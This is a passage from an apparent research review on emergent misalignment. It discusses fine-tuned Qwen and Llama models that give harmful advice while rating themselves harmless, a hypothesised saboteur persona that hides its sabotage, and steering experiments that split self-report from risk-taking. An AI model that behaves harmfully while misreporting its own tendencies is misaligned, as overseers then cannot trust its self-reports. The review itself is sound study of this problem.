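The correlation also hides an exception. Retraining nano, the smallest model, on correct trivia undid 91% of the rise in its self-rating but only 20% of the rise in harm. Part of the difference may come from scoring only the worst of ten answers. If each answer is harmful with probability $p$, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is

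$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

Retraining that cut $p$ from 50% to 10% would be a great improvement, but this chance would fall only from 99.9% to 65%.

Nano's copy retrained on correct trivia was more harmful than its copy trained on insecure code (0.60 against 0.21) but rated itself as less misaligned (0.14 against 0.35). The code-trained copy scored higher than the original on both measures. However, Vaugrante and colleagues note that their code-trained models often produced irrelevant output, such as code. They scored ambiguous answers to the word and language questions as 0.5, which would raise the self-rating of a model that otherwise scored near 0. Irrelevant output would probably also lower its harm score. Incoherence may therefore explain the code-trained copy's scores, but not why the other copy stayed harmful while its self-rating recovered.

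### Coherent and inverted personas

Weckauff and colleagues used many of the same methods but found a much larger gap. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each copy 350 questions. An answer counted as harmful if another model rated it 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Each copy also chose between a description of a harmless AI system and a description of a harmful one in 150 trials.

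| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten runs | Trials in which it chose the harmful system |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, extreme sports, bad medicine | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security | 97% | 0% |
| Legal | 92% | 0% |

The finance, sports and medicine copies are called coherent-persona models because their self-descriptions fit their harmful behavior. The code, security and legal copies are called inverted-persona models because they also behave harmfully, but their self-descriptions fit the harmless system.

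The inverted-persona models' self-reports did change somewhat. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the original Qwen rated itself 0.04, while these three copies rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41. A test that makes the model choose between two descriptions can miss a change of this size.

In another task, the researchers showed each model one of its own answers next to an answer of opposite harmfulness written by the original Qwen, and asked which one the model would be more likely to produce. The finance, sports and medicine models chose their own highly harmful answers 99%, 93% and 88% of the time, but chose their own harmless answers about half the time or less. The insecure-code model chose its own harmless answers 97% of the time and its own highly harmful ones only 14% of the time. The security and legal models showed a similar pattern.

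These results provide little evidence about whether the models recognize their own writing, because the two answers always differed in harmfulness. A model that simply preferred harmless text would claim all of its harmless answers and none of its harmful ones. However, the insecure-code model picked the harmful option 14% of the time when it had written that option and 3% of the time when it had not. This corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.8, so the model may retain some information about its own behavior despite strongly preferring the harmless option. The evidence is weak because the two percentages come from different questions and the original Qwen was instructed to make its harmful answers blunt, which may have made them easier to reject.

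The two groups differed completely on one kind of self-report but hardly differed when the researchers asked the models to predict how harmful a judge would find their answers. All six models predicted too much harm for harmless answers and too little for harmful ones. Weckauff and colleagues point out that any poor predictor whose guesses stay near the middle of the scale would show this pattern.

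### The replication on Llama

With Llama 3.1 70B, the six datasets fell into the same two groups as with Qwen. The finance, sports and medicine versions chose the harmful system 95%, 81% and 76% of the time, while the code, security and legal versions chose it 1%, 10% and 14% of the time. A random split into two groups of three would have matched Qwen's only one time in 20, so the datasets probably determine which pattern appears.

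The gap between self-reports and behavior was smaller in Llama's inverted-persona versions than in Qwen's, because Llama's were less harmful and rated themselves as more misaligned. They also showed less sign of recognizing their own answers. The security version chose the harmful option 30% of the time when that option was its own answer and 29% when it was not.

But the answers in Llama's test were the most harmful of ten attempts. A model that usually answers harmlessly is more likely to produce the harmless alternative, so rejecting the harmful answer as less likely is not necessarily a mistake.

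### Is it a double dissociation?

Weckauff and colleagues call their result a dissociation but do not apply the neuropsychological criteria to it, so the following assessment is not theirs. The security model's single dissociation is complete if self-report is measured by the choice between two systems, but only partial if it is measured by the model's self-rating, because that rating also rose.

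A double dissociation would also require training that changes self-reports but not behavior. None of the six datasets had this effect, since the coherent-persona models changed in both their self-reports and their behavior.

The closest case is an experiment by Weckauff and colleagues, who trained Qwen first on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious and then on harmful financial, medical or sports advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful advice, but they gave harmful answers about as often. When the researchers reversed the order, both harmful answers and self-rated misalignment fell. Training the model to deny consciousness after the harmful advice reduced harmful answers about as much, so claiming to be conscious probably did not cause the reduction.

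The first result shows that self-ratings can change without much change in behavior, but it does not complete the double dissociation. The researchers compared these models with models that were already misaligned, not with the original Qwen. When scored by the worst of ten answers to each question, those models already gave harmful answers to 87–93% of questions, so the rate had little room to rise. The security model's dissociation was also only partial on this self-report measure.

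Two copies can still be opposites in the stronger sense if each shows the larger change on a different measure. The security model was more harmful than any coherent-persona model, but every coherent-persona model identified with the harmful system far more often than the security model did. Adding the insecure-code model produces a reversed association. Harm and identification both rise from the insecure-code model to the finance model, for example, but from finance to security, harm rises further while identification drops from nearly 100% to zero. No single quantity can produce this pattern if both measures are monotonic functions of it.

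### Four percentage points

The difference in self-description is very large, so the reversed association depends on whether the security model is really more harmful. Its harmfulness rate is 97%, compared with 93% for the most harmful coherent-persona model and 87% for the least harmful. With 350 questions, and treating the models' answers as independent, these gaps are about 2.4 and 5 standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

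Variation between training runs is a bigger worry. Weckauff and colleagues trained every copy with the same random seed, and error bars based on the questions cannot show how much the percentages would change with another seed. Repeating the security and finance training ten times each with different seeds would show whether the security copies are consistently more harmful.

If the difference did disappear, one shared representation of harmfulness could explain the results for all six models. Suppose that insecure code raises this representation to 0.4, security and legal data raise it to 0.7, and the other three datasets raise it to 0.9. Suppose also that the share of harmful answers rises until the representation reaches 0.6, then levels off at about 95%, and that the model switches to the harmful description at 0.8. Insecure code would then produce some harm, security and legal data would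 produce nearly maximal harm, and only the other three datasets would also change which description the model chooses. The inverted-persona models' intermediate self-ratings fit this account well.

Scoring the worst of ten answers could even put the models in the wrong order. A model that has a 30% chance of answering any given question harmfully will give at least one harmful answer in ten to about 97% of questions. A model that always answers 93% of the questions harmfully and the rest harmlessly will score 93%. With only one answer per question, the first model would score about 30% and the second 93%. If the security and finance models differed in this way, finance would lead on both measures and there would be no reversed association.

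Whether a self-description counts as wrong also depends on how many runs are used to score the model's behavior. The researchers asked which system the model resembled in its values, tendencies and typical behavior. A model that gives harmful answers 30% of the time is right to say that it typically resembles the harmless system. Every model in the study gave fewer harmful answers when scored on one run than on the worst of ten, so it is fairer to judge these self-descriptions against single answers.

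The Llama results do not clearly repeat the reversed association. The finance, sports and medicine versions were close to the maximum for harm, and all ten answers were low in harm on only six to eight questions. The other three versions were less harmful than their Qwen counterparts, so it is less likely that any of them exceeded the coherent-persona versions.

### What else differed between the datasets

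The two groups of datasets differ in who made them as well as in subject. All three coherent-persona datasets come from Edward Turner and colleagues, while the security and legal data come from James Chua and colleagues and the insecure code from Jan Betley and colleagues. If one team's examples were more blatant, for instance, they might have a stronger effect on self-descriptions. The replication on Llama cannot rule this out because it used the same datasets.

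Researchers could separate these explanations by rewriting the medical advice in the style of the legal advice and training a new copy of the model on it. If the copy then chose the harmless description, style would matter more than subject. Weckauff and colleagues leave open which property of the data is responsible.

### Playing a character

If the coherent-persona models are playing a malicious assistant, they don't need a self-model to call themselves misaligned. Role-playing explains the inverted-persona models less easily, unless they are playing a different character, such as a saboteur who recommends insecure software or gives bad legal advice and hides the sabotage. A single disposition to deceive would then produce both their harmful answers and their favorable self-descriptions.

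The self-ratings count against this explanation, though not decisively. A consistent saboteur should rate itself about as favorably as the original model did, but these models' ratings rose from 0.04 to at least 0.28. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that the data strengthened traits that affect behavior but did little to strengthen traits that affect self-reports. In a preliminary analysis of the activations, they found nearly perpendicular directions for the two kinds of trait, which fits this suggestion.

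The coherent-persona models may also lack a stable character. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on several harmful datasets, using five random seeds, and asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times. Their models included versions of Qwen 2.5 32B trained on risky financial and bad medical advice. Most of the models gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Tagade and colleagues therefore regard emergent misalignment as the breakdown of an aligned character rather than the adoption of a coherent malicious one.

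That conclusion is hard to reconcile with models that identify with the harmful system in 96–100% of trials. But a model could be confused about its name and still answer questions about its values consistently.

### A learned denial

The original Qwen had already been trained to act as an assistant, and such training may teach a model to call itself harmless however it behaves. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, think that fine-tuned models tend to default to such claims when asked about themselves. That would fit the flattering self-reports that Blandfort and Pawar found.

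All six Qwen copies inherited the same habit, so the habit alone cannot explain why only three of them identified with the harmful system. The finance, sports and medicine data would also have had to overcome the habit more effectively than the other three datasets did. This explanation is equivalent to the account with one shared representation and a high threshold for self-description, or to a version of it in which the datasets changed the threshold by different amounts.

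Kutsyk and Zieliński tested whether they could make models describe behavior that the models would not normally report. They used seven copies of Qwen3 14B with hidden habits, such as putting a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes but not into others. For each copy, they found the activation direction that distinguished its training examples from ordinary text. They then trained an adapter to keep that direction active while the copy answered general questions about itself. With these adapters, all seven copies described their habits in at least some answers, but an adapter trained with a random direction produced no such reports.

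These copies could describe a habit once information about it was active during the self-report. This is evidence against the idea that a self-report stays the same because the model cannot describe the behavior. However, the adapter supplied that activity, so the experiment does not show that the information was already present and the model was suppressing it. Applying this method to the security model would help, particularly if its reports named the topics on which it gives the worst advice.

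### The format of the question

Weckauff and colleagues measured harm in free text and identification by a choice between A and B. Fine-tuning can affect these two formats differently even when the questions are not about the model. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that models trained on false answers to questions on subjects such as mathematics and cooking stated the false answers but still assigned higher probability to the true ones in multiple-choice questions. Explaining that gap does not require a separate self-model.

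The same thing could happen if the security model writes harmful advice but still picks harmless options in multiple-choice questions. Researchers could check by asking it to choose between harmful and harmless advice for a user, without mentioning the model itself. If it chose the harmless advice, the gap would be between free text and multiple choice, not between behavior and self-report. The coherent-persona models show that fine-tuning can change multiple-choice answers, but not that it changes them equally easily for every dataset.

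Tagade and colleagues found direct evidence that answer format affects how a model trained on insecure code describes itself. When they asked GPT-4.1 who it was after this training, its answers were still consistent and mostly correct. When they also told it to respond in a Python string, which is a way of writing text in code, its answers became unstable. Format may also explain the result for Qwen's insecure-code model, but it is a less natural explanation for the security and legal models, whose training data consisted of advice.

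The two studies of insecure code also differ in how they asked about alignment. After training on insecure code, Vaugrante and colleagues' full-size GPT-4.1 rated itself 0.59 on the scale from aligned to misaligned, so its self-report clearly changed. Qwen's self-report changed less, but still noticeably, on a similar questionnaire, and did not change when it had to choose between two systems. Some of the apparent disagreement between the studies therefore comes from Qwen's extreme answers on the choice task.

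Harmful fine-tuning may make answers more extreme. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on insecure code and had them answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different characters. For GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. It was 48% after training on secure code, so the insecure code accounted for only part of the increase. A similar tendency could turn a modest difference between the security and finance models into a choice of 0% against 100%.

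Costa and Vicente also found that answers became less consistent when they repeated a question. By itself, that inconsistency would make a model switch between the two systems, but the Qwen models hardly ever switched. A tendency to give extreme answers can exaggerate a difference between datasets, but it cannot create one with a consistent direction, so it does not explain why the same three datasets led both Qwen and Llama toward the harmful system.

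### Self-reports that catch up later

A gap between self-reports and behavior can also be temporary. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used Qwen3 32B to repeat the experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose on behalf of 100 characters with unstated preferences. Atkinson and colleagues saved copies of the model during training and tested how well each copy's reports matched the preferences its choices revealed.

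| Saved copy | Correlation between choices and intended preferences | Correlation between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Examining only the earlier copy would have suggested that the model could act on preferences it could hardly describe, but more training of the same kind largely removed the gap. Scores for both reports and choices rose, so a single quantity could explain the change if accurate reports require more of it than accurate choices do.

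However, more training did not help every model. Versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all learned to make the right choices, but only the largest began to report its new preferences. The 14-billion-parameter version reported them much better when Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if training stores it in an early enough layer for the network's existing mechanisms to put it into words.

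Training on security advice might change behavior in layers too late to affect self-description, whereas training on financial advice might change earlier layers. The security model's self-report would then stay the same because information about the new behavior never reached it, even if the model had no separate representation of itself. A simpler explanation is that the security model has too little of a quantity on which both behavior and self-report depend. Weckauff and colleagues trained each model for a single pass through its data, so they could test this explanation by training the security model for longer. If it began to identify with the harmful system while its behavior stayed about the same, the original gap would reflect how far training had progressed. If the gap persisted, they could restrict training to earlier layers and test again.

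### Prompts that change only the self-report

Studies of models without special fine-tuning come closer to providing the missing half of a double dissociation. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) used prompts to give 12 models an agreeable or self-controlled persona. They then tested how well each score predicted whether a model had received the persona. The table gives the regression coefficients, which are near zero when a score is a poor predictor.

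| Persona | Self-reported trait | Related behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-controlled | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

The prompts clearly changed what the models said about themselves but hardly affected what they did. Prompts with more varied characters had a similarly limited effect in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments. Giving 11 models 30 different characters made their self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But if a model's self-reports had previously failed to predict its behavior in a separate conversation, they still failed to with the characters. For honesty, the correlation between self-reports and behavior fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

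Prompts changed self-reports without much effect on behavior, while fine-tuning the security model did the reverse. These results can't simply be combined, because they involve different models, traits and kinds of intervention. A questionnaire about agreeableness also comes close to repeating a prompt that tells the model to be agreeable, so a model could answer it from the prompt instead of from any representation of its own tendencies. Han and colleagues' sycophancy test requires more, because the model must apply the instruction to a moral dilemma in which a user disagrees with its first answer. A better comparison would give the original Qwen a prompt that describes a reckless character only through past actions, and then use Weckauff and colleagues' tests of self-description and harm.

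## Steering self-report and behavior separately inside a model

In a study of risk-taking, Kocielnik and colleagues used the same kind of intervention on the same models to change self-reports and behavior separately, each with almost no effect on the other. They steered Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B along activation directions and measured how much each direction changed the risks a model took and the risks it said it would take.

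Steering allows a fairer comparison of self-report and behavior than earlier studies could make, because researchers can add the same direction to the model's activations during a questionnaire and during a game. If a gap between the two resulted only from how the questions were asked, it should then disappear.

### Two games, two questionnaires and nine methods

In the Columbia Card Task, a player faces 32 face-down cards. Most cards earn points, but a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. The researchers told the model how many loss cards there were and what the stakes were, then asked how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money, which the player loses if the balloon bursts. The model had to say in advance how many times it would pump.

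Instead of collecting written answers, the researchers read the probability of each possible number and computed

$$\log \frac{P(\text{more than half the maximum})}{P(\text{half the maximum or less})}$$

This score can rise even if the model's most likely answer stays the same.

They used two questionnaires for self-reports. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements about personality, none of which mentions risk. They combined its five traits into one score, because people who take more risks tend to be more extraverted and open, and less neurotic, agreeable and conscientious. In the other questionnaire, DOSPERT, respondents say how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income at the horse races.

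They built directions by nine methods, which fall into four groups:

- **Risk descriptions** (three methods) contrast bold people with cautious ones, for example someone who puts a large share of their income into a speculative stock and someone who keeps it in savings accounts.
- **Personality profiles** (two methods) contrast the personality of a typical risk-taker with its opposite, without mentioning risk.
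- **Own choices** (two methods) use no descriptions. The researchers ranked versions of a game by how boldly the model itself would play them, then compared its activations on the boldest and the most cautious.
- **Task instructions** (two methods) contrast instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game.

Any added vector disturbs a network a little, so the researchers also tried eight random directions in each model and used the spread of those directions' effects as their unit. They counted an output as moved only if it shifted by more than 3.5 units in the intended direction. They averaged each effect over 20 variations in details such as the model's role and the layers they steered.

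### A double dissociation

| Source of the direction | Median effect on behavior | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |

Steering with directions from risk descriptions and personality profiles changed self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behavior in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Directions from the model's own choices changed behavior in all 16 combinations, though they usually affected self-report no more than a random direction might.

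This is a double dissociation in the strong sense, because own-choice directions affect behavior more than trait directions do, while trait directions have the larger effect on self-report. A single quantity that raised both outputs could not produce this pattern.

A direction may fail to move an output because it is a poor estimate of what the model represents. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the activation differences used to compute a vector point in similar directions. But most of the trait directions that failed to move behavior did move self-report, and every own-choice direction moved behavior. These directions could therefore steer the model, though they had little effect on one of the two outputs.

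Stronger steering did not change the pattern. At strengths from half to eight times the standard level, the average effect of trait directions on behavior stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 units. At high strengths, a few trait directions did affect the behavior of particular models, though not always as intended. Three of them made Qwen more cautious in the card game.

The trait descriptions had more influence when the researchers put them in a prompt as text. Behavior then shifted roughly a fifth as much as self-report did, measured in log-odds, so information about traits can reach behavior to some extent. Part of the shift in behavior may come from the model treating the description as an instruction about how to play.

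### What the directions might contain

Task instructions appear to be an exception. They moved behavior in 11 of 16 combinations and self-report in 24 of 32, which is consistent with a single representation of risk affecting both. But in both games a bolder answer is also a larger number, so the researchers built twelve directions for surface features, such as an instruction to choose a large number or the format of a rating scale. The direction from the instructions "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards" shifted the card game by 2.9 log-odds, compared with 1.9 for the direction from an explicit command to take risks.

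After the researchers removed all twelve surface directions from the task-instruction vectors, 32% of the behavioral effect remained, with a 95% interval of 18–47%. This estimate depends on how they averaged, and dividing the average remaining effect by the average original effect gives 14% instead. On either calculation, the remaining behavioral effect was too small to count as a movement at any dose. About two thirds of the effect on self-report remained.

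This correction may go too far, because being bold in this game means turning over many cards. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended policy. A game in which the bold choice is a smaller number, such as how many cards to insure against loss, would separate willingness to take risks from a preference for large numbers.

Own-choice directions kept 74% of their behavioral effect in the same test, but they may have another confound. A model should turn over more cards when there are fewer loss cards, so its boldest choices probably come from the safest-looking boards. A direction that separates bold choices from cautious ones may therefore represent how safe the board looks. Adding it would then make the model play as if the deck held fewer loss cards. A person who undercounted the loss cards would also turn over too many cards, but they would be no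 bolder and would have no reason to answer a personality questionnaire differently. Researchers could check this by asking the steered model how likely the next card is to be a loss.

The self-report scores also have a weakness, because directions for large numbers shifted the Big Five score by 0.11–0.29 log-odds, not far below the 0.15–0.44 for the main steering directions. A bias toward high ratings would mostly cancel out in the Big Five score, but it would look like a taste for risk on DOSPERT, which has no reversed items. Personality profiles had almost the same effect on both questionnaires (8.9 and 8.8 units), so a rating bias probably doesn't explain all of their effect.

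### Removing directions from the vector and from the model

Kocielnik and colleagues used two tests to find out whether the directions depend on one another. The first removes a direction $q$ from the steering vector before adding the vector to the model. If the effect shrinks, it depended on the vector's component along $q$. The second removes $q$ from the model's activations at every layer and token while the model runs. If the effect shrinks, some step between the vector and the answer depended on $q$, even if the vector had no component along it.

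Suppose the activations are three numbers $(b, s, n)$, and $n$ determines the model's answer. A later layer copies $b$ into $n$ when the model plays a game, and $s$ into $n$ when it answers a questionnaire. Adding $(1, 0, 0)$ before that layer then changes only behavior, and adding $(0, 1, 0)$ changes only self-report. Each vector has a zero $n$ component, so removing $n$ from the vectors makes no difference, but removing $n$ from the activations while the model runs eliminates both effects.

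The researchers removed from each vector the component it shared with directions for the other output, and the effects changed little. The task-instruction vectors kept 97% of their effect on behavior and 102% of their effect on self-report, and the own-choice vectors kept 92% of their effect on behavior. The vectors therefore do not rely on a shared component at the point where they enter the model.

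Removing directions from the running model had a much larger effect. The table shows what remained after the researchers removed other groups of directions that change the same output.

| Direction added | Output | Removed from the vector | Removed from the running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Behavior | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices | Behavior | 92% | 40% |
| Risk descriptions | Self-report | 72% | 38% |
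| Personality profiles | Self-report | 76% | 32% |

Directions that enter separately can therefore depend on the same later processing. These figures concern directions for the same output, so they do not show that self-report and behavior share processing. More relevant evidence comes from removing own-choice directions from the running model, which left task instructions with only 29% of their effect on self-report. Adding own-choice directions hardly changes self-report, yet another direction's effect on self-report seems to depend on them. The researchers report this dependence but do not interpret it.

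The shared step may have little to do with risk. Removing the twelve surface directions from the running model eliminated the steering effect on self-reports, while removing twelve random directions left 99% of it. Perhaps every vector depends on whatever turns an internal signal into a number on a scale. But removing the surface directions also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may simply have disrupted the models' ability to answer.

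Adding a vector, as both tests do, shows that a direction can change an output, but not that the model normally uses it. Brain lesions are different because HM and KF lost something they had used before their injuries. To test for normal use in a model, researchers could remove the own-choice directions from an unsteered model and see whether its play stopped responding to the odds while its self-reports stayed the same. They would also need to show that removing the trait directions changed the self-reports while play still responded to the odds.

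### Pushing the two outputs apart

Kocielnik and colleagues also steered self-report and behavior at the same time. When they pushed both the same way, both shifted in the same direction 91% of the time. When they pushed them opposite ways, the two moved apart in 89% of attempts with Qwen, 83% with Llama, 70% with Ministral and 69% with OLMo. These rates exclude combinations where the self-report direction did not work on its own.

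The 69% figure counts only the direction of each shift, not its size. If self-report had moved at random, it and behavior would have moved in opposite directions about half the time, so the baseline is 50%. Models that took more risk while reporting less were about as common as models that took less risk while reporting more.

Together, the two sets of rates form a reversed association. In a simulation where one direction moved both outputs, the outputs never moved in opposite directions. The reversed association adds little to the double dissociation, because two selective directions should produce it whenever their effects are roughly additive. But it does show that these models have no strong mechanism for keeping their self-reports consistent with their behavior.

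Self-report and behavior were somewhat coupled. They moved apart about 3.8 percentage points less often for each unit that steering with the behavior direction alone shifted self-report the same way as behavior.

### Right angles are the default

The directions that move behavior are nearly orthogonal to those that move self-report, meaning that they are almost at right angles. It is tempting to conclude that separate mechanisms produce the two outputs. But two directions picked at random in a space of $d$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about

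$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.012, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.3 degrees. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives a precise mathematical account of why random directions in such spaces are almost always nearly orthogonal. Therefore, only a large cosine between two directions needs an explanation.

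Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions that moved the same output were more closely aligned than directions that moved different outputs, with an average absolute cosine 0.41 higher. However, both behavior directions in this comparison came from the model's own choices, and all five self-report directions came from descriptions of people. The closer alignment could therefore result from either the shared source or the shared output.

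Two other results from the study make orthogonality weak evidence of separate mechanisms. The directions built from task instructions and from the model's own choices both change behavior, yet they are also nearly orthogonal to each other. Most directions change so much across layers that a direction built at one layer is nearly orthogonal to its counterpart eight layers away. If orthogonality implied separate mechanisms, the model would have two mechanisms for playing the card game, and most directions would belong to a different mechanism every eight layers.

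Orthogonal vectors can even have exactly the same effect. If an output depends only on the first of two activations, adding (1, 1) or (1, −1) raises it by the same amount, although the vectors are at right angles. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the general argument. For small changes, the effect of a vector $v$ on the output is approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then

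$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

so adding any amount of $v_0$ changes the vector's angle but not its effect.

They also built vectors for five traits, such as politeness, by two methods in two models. The cosine between the two vectors for a trait ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This experiment is less convincing than the algebra, because two vectors that hardly changed the output would also seem equivalent. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a more striking example, in which a search found over 800 orthogonal directions that each made a model write code, though the model presumably didn't have 800 mechanisms for doing so.

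A small overlap between vectors can also have a large effect. Removing surface features from a task-instruction vector shortened it by only 5% but reduced its behavioral effect by 59%. If the original vector has length 1, the removed part has length $\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.31$. The angle between two vectors, whether small or large, is therefore a poor guide to whether they share a mechanism. Evidence for separation has to come from the vectors' effects, as it did when ablating subspaces separated two tasks in recurrent networks.

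### Harm and self-assessment in the misaligned models

In a preliminary analysis of the six misaligned Qwen models, Weckauff and colleagues computed two directions for each model, one from the contrast between its harmful and harmless answers and another from the contrast between its misaligned and aligned self-ratings. They found that the cosine between the two directions was close to zero in every model. They suggest that the models encode harmful behavior and self-assessment independently, and that this could explain why some models behave harmfully without calling themselves harmful.

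But the directions were just as close to orthogonal in the finance, sports and medicine models, whose self-descriptions did match their behavior. Because all six models share this near-orthogonality, it cannot explain why only three of them call themselves harmless, and could at most explain why a gap between self-description and behavior is possible.

The directions also came from different tasks, the behavior direction from free text and the self-assessment direction from questionnaire answers. The activations came from the answer tokens themselves, so the self-assessment direction may partly reflect which word or number the model was writing. Researchers could test how much the format matters by building one direction for harmful behavior from free text and another from multiple-choice answers. If those two were also nearly orthogonal, the original result would be weak evidence about self-assessment.

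Weckauff and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize either harmful answers or misaligned self-ratings from the activations. Each kind worked well on its own task, even in models it had not been trained on, but neither worked reliably on the other's task. This is somewhat better evidence than the angles, because a probe could have transferred by using any large enough overlap. The different formats are still a problem, though.

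The security, legal and medical models had similar directions for harmful behavior. The cosine was 0.81 between the security and legal models and at least 0.70 between each of them and the medical model. The directions therefore do not divide neatly into the same two groups as the models. The medical model seems to represent harmful answers much as the security model does, even though the two describe themselves in opposite ways.

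All of this evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not add or remove either direction. A useful next step would be to add the harm direction to the original Qwen while it answers questions about itself. If the same steering strength made its advice harmful but left its self-ratings unchanged, that would be a single dissociation based on causal evidence.

### Cards and balloons

The study's own data provide the strongest objection to reading the steering results as evidence for two mechanisms. Kocielnik and colleagues built own-choice directions from the card game and, separately, from the balloon game, then tested each direction on both games. These are the results for one of the two methods, in log-odds.

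| Direction built from | Effect on the card game | Effect on the balloon game |
|---|---|---|
| Choices about cards | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Choices about balloons | 0.03 | 1.63 |

This is also a double dissociation by the same strict standard. Across both methods and all four models, own-choice directions kept only 7% of their effect (95% interval 3–13%) when the researchers applied them to the other game. If a double dissociation between self-report and behavior is enough to show separate mechanisms, then the model also has separate mechanisms for gambling with cards and gambling with balloons, and testing a third game might add another.

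The gap between behavior and self-report is also not clearly wider than the gap between the games. In the study's units, own-choice directions had a median effect of 42.1 on behavior and 1.8 on self-report, or about 4% as much. On this evidence, a direction built from one game has about as little effect on the other game as it does on a questionnaire.

One response is to accept the extra divisions. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study of people in which performance on different gambling tasks correlated only weekly across tasks and with self-reported willingness to take risks. Language models may likewise have no general willingness to take risks that governs what they do. If so, a model has many task-specific procedures, and there is no single behavior policy for a self-model to be separate from. A self-report about risk in general would then have no single thing to describe, so its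 failure to match behavior in the card game would be unsurprising.

Another response is that the own-choice directions are too narrow to represent the behavior policy. If they represent how safe a card board looks, they should have little effect on balloons. The dissociation between the games would then not show that the policy consists of separate mechanisms, but the dissociation between self-report and behavior would lose half of its support for the same reason.

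Self-report is more unified than behavior. Trait directions moved both questionnaires, even though one never mentions risk, so answers to both probably depend on something in common. To draw a boundary between self-report and behavior, researchers would also need a direction that moved several kinds of risky behavior but no questionnaire. They could look for one by averaging the model's choices across many gambles, so that features of any one game tend to cancel out.

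### Which explanations survive

Kocielnik and colleagues point out that they studied only risk-taking, in mid-sized models, and measured single decisions rather than actions over many steps. In the balloon game, models rarely answered with a bare number, so the scores rest on answers that together received only about 4% of the probability. The researchers add that their surface controls are incomplete, but argue that any cue they missed would make the dissociation look smaller than it is. That is plausible for task instructions, which seemed to link the two outputs, but it doesn't hold for the models' own choices, because a hidden cue about the safety of the board would make the dissociation look larger.

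The gap seems unlikely to be just an artefact of how the model was asked, because the same directions had different effects on questionnaires and games. A weaker version of this explanation may still hold, that a direction works best in settings like the one it came from. The own-choice directions came from the moment before the model named a number in a particular game, and they worked in that game and almost nowhere else. The trait directions came from descriptions of people, and they worked on questions that ask for such a description. However, the methods ranked in a broadly similar order under prompting and steering, with a rank correlation of 0.62. This counts against the weaker version, because where the researchers read the activations cannot affect a prompt.

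The results are also compatible with a single representation that has separate readouts for self-report and behavior, though they count against the simplest form of this account. It predicts that some direction changes both outputs, and the only directions that did so lost most of their effect on behavior when their surface cues were removed. But the search covered only nine methods. Without altering any of Gemma's weights, Wang and colleagues found a vector that changes both its choices and its self-descriptions. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen a weak link between self-report and behavior, but in Gemma, at least, one vector could already affect both without fine-tuning. Training a vector on risky choices in these four models, then testing it on the same games and questionnaires, would show whether the averaging methods missed such a direction.

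Separate representations fit the steering results most directly, but the results suggest that there are many, rather than one for self-report and one for behavior. The study also does not establish whether the models have self-models at all. The trait directions come from text about what a person is like, so steering with them may make the model answer as a character with that trait. The researchers did not ask the steered models to rate any other model, so the results cannot show whether these directions change how a model represents itself or something more general.
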